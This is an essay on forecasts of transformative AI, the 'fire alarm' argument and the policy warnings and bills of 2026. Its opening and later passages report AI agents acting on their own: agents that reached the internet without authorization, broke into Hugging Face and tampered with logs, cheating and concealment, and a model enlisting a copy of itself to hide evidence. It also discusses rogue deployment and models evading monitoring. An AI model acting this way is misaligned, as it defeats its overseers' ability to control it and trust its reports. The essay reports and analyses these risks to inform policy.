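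### Has there already been plenty of warning?

Someone could reasonably reply that people have already had enough warning. METR's chart has been public since March 2025, and the estimated trend has steepened since. In May 2026, METR reported that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It said they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, but more robust ones would become substantially more plausible within months.

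Real incidents have also become public. Chan and colleagues describe one in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They then tried to tamper with the records of their actions. In 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

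METR's president testified about such events to a US Senate subcommittee in September, at a hearing on "rogue AI". METR published the statement as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Companies have also made embarrassing disclosures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists disclosures from Anthropic's 186-page August report, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

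These incidents are good evidence against the idea that dangerous AI would arrive with no sign. Rodney Brooks predicted that less capable and less troublesome machines would come first, and they have. But while the incidents show that models can misbehave and are becoming more capable, they don't show how close AI research is to accelerating by itself. Judging that would require measurements of how quickly the research is speeding up, which companies redact or don't collect, and which even insiders find hard to interpret.

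Much of this warning also depended on models misbehaving in ways that people could see. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, since this suggested that the company would catch worse behavior. But in some of the incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. A long period without incidents could therefore mean either that developers had solved the problem or that their monitoring no longer detected it.

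## Forecasts of the date and how forecasters have done

Forecasts of when AI will transform the world range from next year to the next century, partly because they refer to different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several: the first AI with some particular ability, its first large effect on the physical world, the moment AI takes over AI research, the point after which human decisions can't change the outcome, an open takeover by AI, and everybody's death. A forecaster could expect the first of these in 2027 and still think the last will never happen.

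### Dates from hardware

Moravec used the oldest method, which is to extend the trend in computer prices to the date when a cheap computer would match the raw speed of a brain. He put that date in the 2020s, but such a computer could exist without any software that thinks.

Vinge wrote in a 1993 essay that he would be surprised if an intelligence greater than ours were created before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes, including biological improvement of the human mind and very close links between people and computers, so AI is only one way for his forecast to come true.

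Kurzweil expects a machine to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, in which judges hold long typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. He expects the singularity in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all the human intelligence of 2005.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra updated Moravec's method to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI, then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. The median date was around 2050. In a retrospective quoted by a reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander found that the forecast came close on spending and chip prices but assumed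 that software would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over six years, the higher rate gives a 729-fold gain instead of a fivefold one, which makes the date from Cotra's method earlier.

### Dates from experts

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times since 2016. Its main question is when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 and 2022, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by about 2060, and in 2023 by 2047. It also asked some researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely, and in 2023 they gave that a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap between the 2023 answers comes from the wording of the questions.

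Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the first two rounds. An "expert" was anyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Only 21% of those invited answered in 2016 and 17% in 2022. About 45 of the 740 people in the second round had taken part in the first. Publishing at a conference also isn't evidence of forecasting skill.

A newer panel adds superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The panel forecast when a commercially available AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Both groups gave an 80%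 chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

The exact question was when more than half of the panel would agree that such an AI exists, which could be some time after it does. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organizes the panel, made an error in an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, about questions that, like this one, depend on what other panelists think. It corrected the error after readers found it.

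The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR measured 3.1 hours for a model released in April 2026. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 129 days since then, as the 50% horizon has, it passed eight hours around October 2026, though METR's current tasks are too short to confirm this. The experts clearly expected progress to slow sharply.

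### Dates from trends and company targets

Extending METR's trend gives much earlier dates than the surveys do. A project that takes one person six months is about 1,000 hours of work. The 50% horizon was 17.4 hours in April 2026 and would need to double 5.8 more times to reach that length, which would take about 25 months at the recent rate. Models would then be able to automate months-long research projects around mid-2028, if research resembles METR's self-contained software tasks and a 50% success rate counts as automation.

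Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a reason to expect it sooner in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Cotra points out that people can seldom split a one-hour task but can nearly always split a one-year project. If most long projects are collections of two-week jobs, AI agents that can do 80 hours of work might manage projects of any size by dividing them up. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because planning how to divide a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

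The AI Futures Project uses the same trend to forecast the date of what it calls an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data and partly on judgment. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, lowering the requirement brings the date forward by about six months.

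Companies also set targets. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the automated researcher as a system that can carry out larger research projects on its own. Altman added that the company might completely fail to meet these targets. Companies know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, but they also want to impress investors.

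### The revisions of autumn 2026

As late as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. METR then published an assessment of research at Anthropic, estimating that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

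Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this is AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

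The group tried several methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of research tasks that AI has automated at Anthropic gives late 2027, and extending the trend in staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives a median of February 2027. Assuming a speedup of 1.2 in May makes that date later, because it implies slower growth since then.

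The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on evidence from the same few months at one company. Lifland and his co-authors name METR's report as their largest single influence, though readers cannot check much of it because of Anthropic's redactions. If the true speedup is near the bottom of METR's range, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast a fairly similar event for 2050. The panel answered six months earlier and required an affordable commercial product, but those differences can't explain a gap of more than two decades. The two groups mainly disagree about whether automated research will keep accelerating or run into obstacles that nobody has measured yet.

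Other forecasters have changed their views too. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close existed by the end of 2028. He complains that many of these people are only now accepting evidence that was public months earlier.

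Ten months earlier, in January 2026, forecasts were moving the other way. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who said many people were choosing later dates as they realized "how jagged AI performance is". *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks individual forecasters and finds that they generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. A forecaster who has used all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so long runs in one direction suggest that forecasters react too slowly or copy one another.

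### How recent forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what those leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

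The results of a survey of 421 people are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the respondents were mostly junior AI professionals and that half of the group expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The table combines the group's median forecasts with some of the forecasts that Todd scored. All revenue figures are annualized.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
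|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (survey) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% (survey) | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% (survey) | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey) | $30.4 billion |
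| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% (survey) | 0.6% |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast, made in August 2025, was lower than what the survey's forecasters had already predicted for a year earlier. So at least one group, which was unusually bullish, foresaw most of the progress on benchmarks, but its revenue forecast was off by a factor of two.

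Todd blames his misses on two errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a steady number of points, but a rise from 2% to 4% is more like a rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%.

Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Superforecasters had done no better on an easier question. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that they gave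 a 2.3% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, well below even Christiano's 8%.

Todd's conclusion has exceptions besides the company leaders. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was also too fast overall. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised the figure to 75%. Todd puts overall progress at 70% to 90% of that pace. But the scenario gave the leading company $38 billion in revenue for September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues have since stressed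 that 2027 was their most likely year and that their median dates were later.

On January 14, 2026, Cotra, who had come third in the survey of 421, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about half of that median and solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December if anyone could still measure it. Cotra still gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, but could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out.

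The other was the "Think Fast" forecast for models that answer without writing out any reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra overtook years early. The estimate of Astra's time horizon is shaky, though. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gets 2.5 hours from its main fit to the real tests, and 19 minutes after adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assuming the model would fail them all. But even the low end of its wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

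So recent errors have mostly been in one direction, but they aren't independent, because a few surprises, such as the reasoning models of 2024, explain many of them. Most of the questions also concern programming, mathematics and revenue, where progress is fast and easy to count. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of who is right about when machines will outdo humans at everything. In the survey, people who expected this by 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate forecasts for 2025.

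### Promises that failed

Early AI researchers made the opposite error and expected progress much too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous catalogue, collects many of their statements. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem by 1968. A program settled a modest open problem in algebra in 1996, but the famous results did not come until 2026.

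Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". The same year, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, expected in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. According to the archive, Moravec was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

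These forecasters knew more about AI than almost anyone else alive. Simon and Newell had written a program that proved theorems in logic, and they inferred from its success at one hard intellectual task that AI could do all the others. That was a mistake, because AI doesn't acquire abilities in the order humans do. Their computers also had only about as much processing power as an insect's brain.

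A list of failures can't show how often such forecasts fail, since it leaves out the successes. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), another anonymous site, tries to count both. It has settled only five forecasts, and four of them were wrong. One was Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. In another, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code at Anthropic. Amodei's forecast was wrong about the date and about the industry as a whole, but it was much closer than Simon's.

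Today's forecasters can extend measured trends, which Simon could not, and they find out within months if they are wrong. Their forecasts for the next year or two are therefore more credible than his were. These advantages help much less in forecasting what happens once AI runs its own research, because nobody has data from that situation.

### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

Yudkowsky argued against Aaronson by citing flight and atomic energy as advances that looked remote just before they came. People who make this argument usually name Wilbur Wright, Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi.

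The example of Wilbur Wright holds up, though the evidence comes from Wright himself. In a speech in Paris in 1908, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. They flew in December 1903. His doubt was reasonable at the time, because their 1901 glider had produced much less lift than the published tables led them to expect. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of small model wings, and learned how to design better ones.

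Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Newspaper reports show that he was discussing experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms. He was right that this process uses far more energy than it releases, because nearly all the particles miss. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a different method, a chain reaction in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons. Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor nine years later. The historian John Jenkin has pointed out that Rutherford privately advised a senior British defence official to keep an eye on the subject.

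According to Szilard's recollections, Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" in early 1939. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky describes Fermi's estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which makes Fermi sound more dismissive than he was. Things with a ten percent chance happen one time in ten, so the forecast may not have been a mistake.

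All three remarks are famous because of what happened next. In 1989 most physicists doubted that two chemists had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, but people rarely cite that as a lesson about experts, because the physicists were right. Cases chosen for their irony can't show how often experts miss an advance that is close. Wright's case shows that someone leading the work can believe success is fifty years away when it is two, so AI isn't necessarily far off just because a leading researcher thinks it is. Simon's case is equally good evidence against trusting a leading researcher who thinks AI is near.

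### What a median date leaves out

A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2050 therefore doesn't guarantee 24 years in which to prepare, though people often read it that way. The forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute shows why that reading is wrong. The experts' percentages assume that the event happens this century, so the last column multiplies them by the 80% chance that it does. The result is approximate because it combines the median answers to separate questions.

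| Expert-level AI in non-physical work by | If it comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' median forecast moves to about 2057 once it includes the chance that the singularity won't come this century. The same experts give a 20% chance that it comes by 2039. If preparing takes thirteen years and people start now, they have about a 20% chance of being too late. If they wait until 2037 because the median would still be twenty years away, they will have two years left before 2039.

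The median also doesn't show when the early cases would fall. Suppose the experts moved all the probability they now give to arrival before 2039 into 2028. The chance of expert-level AI within about two years would rise to 20%, but the median would not change. A forecaster who was certain that it would come between 2045 and 2055 could give the same conditional median of 2050 with no chance of early arrival. The chance of arrival within the next few years matters far more than the median to someone deciding whether to prepare now, and Rabi's point applies to that chance.

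People also can't count on the median forecast moving closer well before the event. The AI Futures Project reported almost no change in its forecast, then announced less than three months later that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If the group is right, one of the world's most attentive forecasting teams revised its date between two and fourteen months before the event.

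## Whether a warning would leave time to act

Waiting for a sign before preparing is safe only if the time between the sign and the danger is longer than preparation takes. People may also spend some of that time arguing about whether the sign is real. If a sign comes three years before the danger, people dispute it for one year, and preparation then takes five, they finish three years too late.

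Suppose that preparing for dangerous AI takes five years, and that there is a 10% chance it will arrive sooner. People who start now will be unprepared only in that 10% of cases, and even then they will have done part of the work. People who wait for a warning will be unprepared in those cases too, and also whenever the warning comes less than five years ahead. If it comes early enough in 60% of the remaining cases, waiting fails in another 36% of all cases, for a total of 46%.

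The numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. Someone certain that the danger was at least twenty years away could ignore the signs and start in fifteen years. A modest chance of early arrival, such as the 20% by 2039 that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, rules out that delay, and the risk of short notice rules out waiting for a sign. So the case for starting now depends on believing that the singularity could be near and could come with little notice, but not on believing that it is near.

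### Uncertainty as a reason for calm

Nobody knows when such AI will arrive, so it could arrive early. People often conclude from the same uncertainty that there is no point in worrying yet. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" and reduces it to two steps: the situation is completely uncertain, therefore it will be fine.

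Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, and that extinction by AI is one distant possibility among many. Alexander asks what people would think if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. They wouldn't assume it was harmless just because they couldn't predict what it would do. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't show that the danger was small, because the possibilities aren't equally likely, and a long enough list could make any danger look negligible.

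Historical estimates of the risk that AI wipes out humanity depend on what AI is compared to. No major invention has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced its human-like predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

Cowen also argues, more convincingly, that destruction is easier to describe than the many small adjustments by which a society copes, so people who discuss the subject for long tend to become gloomier. That is a good reason to distrust high estimates of the risk, but not to put the risk at zero. Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, to give a statement a 50% chance, also has a problem, because "before 2030", "in the 2030s" and "after 2039" can't all have a 50% chance.

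### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that people who plan to act when the signs are clear will wait until it is too late. It starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They left students in a room to fill in questionnaires, and within a minute smoke began pouring from a vent. Most students who were alone left to report it, within about two minutes according to Gizmodo, but those who were with others usually stayed in the room.

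| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to act, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In five of the eight groups, nobody reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

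Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something that may be harmless. Each person tries to appear calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm lets people leave without embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It has this effect even though most alarms are false and smoke coming under a door is a stronger sign of fire.

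Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AI will show many signs of progress, but none that people will generally accept as a warning. Whenever a machine does something impressive, people can decide that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did when Deep Blue won at chess. Researchers also tend to judge how far away human-level AI is by how hard their own work feels, and it always feels hard because companies don't pay them to do what is already easy. Meanwhile the tools improve, and the date when human-level AI arrives depends on what the best-informed team knows, which other researchers may not know.

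At a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, sounding less sure about the next two years than they had about the next few decades. One suggested that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named getting a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a word such as "it" refers to.

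He also suggests a way for readers to test whether their hesitation is about the evidence. He asks them to imagine that they and everyone else believe AI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone else thinks it proper to act. If acting feels quite different in that case, their hesitation was about other people's opinions.

Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that people see others looking relaxed and conclude there is no danger. The students who stayed said they had thought it wasn't smoke, which was correct because the psychologists had faked it. If other people's calm changes what someone believes, clearer evidence should help, but if the obstacle is embarrassment, people need permission to react.

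The experiment was small, and people in groups are not always passive. Skeptoid describes a later study of video recordings from three places, in which someone intervened in about 90% of public conflicts and help was more likely when more people were present. But the evidence about AI is more like faint smoke, which is harder to recognize than a fight.

### Whether anyone needs an alarm

Grace (2021), who led the AI Impacts study of technological jumps, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that even real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well, and people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and responded readily when a person in a vest told them to go. People also ignore alarms in airports and hospitals. All ten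 people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in its restaurant, where some customers were reportedly reluctant to leave before finishing or paying for their meals. Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation is.

Fire alarms probably save most lives by waking people up or alerting those too far away to see the smoke. They also give a nervous person an impersonal reason to leave. In schools and dormitories, the alarm has authority behind it, because people who stay inside will get into trouble. Someone wrote the evacuation rule long before any fire, when being cautious didn't look like fear. Grace concludes that people who want caution in an emergency should write the policy in advance and from a distance.

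Grace agrees that shame makes people less cautious than they should be, but thinks it slows them down rather than paralyzing them. When there might be a fire, somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person goes to look, and concern grows. Two scientific concerns also grew without a moment at which everybody suddenly agreed. A few worried scientists were investigating damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence in 1976 that certain chemicals were destroying it. Several countries then banned some uses of those chemicals. Concern about experiments that combine DNA from different organisms also began with a few people, and other scientists opposed those people until the end.

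Both histories support Grace's account, but the process needs time. Chemists published the ozone hypothesis in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, in 1987. Thirteen years was quick for a treaty and soon enough for the ozone layer, which was thinning gradually, but it would be far too slow for an intelligence explosion.

### Signs chosen in advance

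If there is no natural warning sign, people can try to agree on one beforehand. In *MIT Technology Review* in 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed four, which he called canaries after the birds miners used to detect bad air. They were AI that frames its own learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people do, AI doctors that can handle the range of a physician's work, and a program that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Until one of these appeared, Etzioni thought, Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars was entirely correct. Once one did, he expected "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

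Conversational AI, one of the proposed warning signs, arrived years ago. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that some people saw ChatGPT's release in 2022 as a partial fire alarm, and that interest in AI safety rose significantly afterward. But people did not agree that human-level AI was near, and no plan took effect. People can still argue about whether the signs involving self-driving cars and AI doctors have appeared, because the answer depends on what counts as human-level driving and how much of a doctor's work an AI has to do.

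The canary about framing problems matters most to an intelligence explosion, and its state is just as debatable. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. They call it an early proof of concept and warn that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

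A point-by-point reply, *Response to Oren Etzioni*, finds a contradiction in the plan. Etzioni chose signs that would show major breakthroughs were on the way, then assumed a long delay between the signs and the danger. Signs that are good at predicting breakthroughs may still come too late for people to prepare. The response compares this to funding disease control only after a local epidemic has begun.

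Etzioni also chose the signs by intuition. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a more systematic method, in which experts map how one milestone leads to others. That could produce better signs, but someone would still have to decide what people must do when each one appears.

### The warnings of 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Kahn reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory.

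In their September 28 paper, Chan and colleagues wrote that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close", though they also said that it might never begin. They asked governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to slow or limit it, and prepare for the effects. Their co-authors included Pachocki, Hinton, Bengio and Anthropic's Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were by then investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most with no known harm.

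Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, had also called for a slowdown that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would set a minimum time between model generations, so even a strong feedback loop would take longer to accelerate.

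Washington's response was mixed. In mid-September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

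Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by December 4, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

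### Whether it was an alarm

The warnings had much of the effect that Yudkowsky thought no sign would have. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all backed Amodei's September call. Yudkowsky had predicted that just before the end, the heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles about how foolish it was to worry. An employee who worries about AI in public now joins over a thousand colleagues on record and the company's chief executive.

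In April 2022, a post called *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, to declare that human-level AI might be close. Its author soon retracted the appeal as "rash and ill-conceived" and apologized.

Yudkowsky correctly predicted, however, that no sign would be clear enough for everybody to accept. The president called the danger a hoax in September, the same month as the warnings. *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were seeking rules to serve themselves. Overall, the year fits Grace's account better, because concern rose step by step as people with something to lose spoke up and made it easier for others to do so.

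The public warning in 2026 was serious, but it obliged nobody to act. Companies took a few steps voluntarily. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, though it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Pachocki expressed hope for slowdowns in the same posts in which OpenAI said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Everyone in the industry could therefore agree that slowing down is right, know that the others agree, and still wait for somebody else to start. For this reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of verifying that companies and countries are keeping any agreement to slow down. These tools take time to build and test, so even a warning that persuades everybody could come too late.

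### Seventeen months and eighteen months

According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. In the feedback model with r at 1.39, progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after AI takes over all the research. If Congress passed the bill on the day AI took over, most measures would start about a month after progress reached that speed.

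The result changes if Congress acts earlier. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target, and if that amounts to full automation, which is more than the target requires, progress would be ten times as fast by August 2029. A law passed this month would take effect in June 2028, fourteen months before that, while one passed in March 2028 would take effect in September 2029, a month after it.

This comparison is only illustrative. The 17 months come from a simplified model with uncertain inputs, and the acceleration could come much sooner or fade out. A legislature can also move faster in an emergency than a draft bill suggests, or fail to pass the bill for years. But the two periods are similar enough that a government can't assume it would have time to write rules if it waited until the acceleration was obvious.

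### The case for waiting

Early preparation can easily be designed for the wrong kind of AI. Someone who designed controls for the AI of 2010 would have known nothing about large language models. In the five-year example, starting now prevents failure in 36% of cases if the early work fits the AI that people eventually build. If it has only a one-in-four chance of fitting, the figure drops to 9%. Etzioni adds that speculation about superintelligence distracts from existing problems, such as AI's effect on jobs and discrimination in credit scoring.

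Better tools may also make the same work, including safety research, easier later. This is Yudkowsky's own point about tools, used here to argue against him. A task that takes a team of researchers a year today might take AI agents a week in 2028, so there is a reasonable case for postponing work that AI will soon do well.

That case is much weaker for preparations that take time in the physical world or in politics. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and administer them one person at a time. In computer security, attack and defense might both move at the speed of AI, although organizations can still be slow to install the defenses. Auditors need training and emergency plans need rehearsal, whatever design the AI turns out to have. Some design work also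 has to come early, because finding out whether one approach to building AI is safer than another is most useful before companies have committed to an approach.

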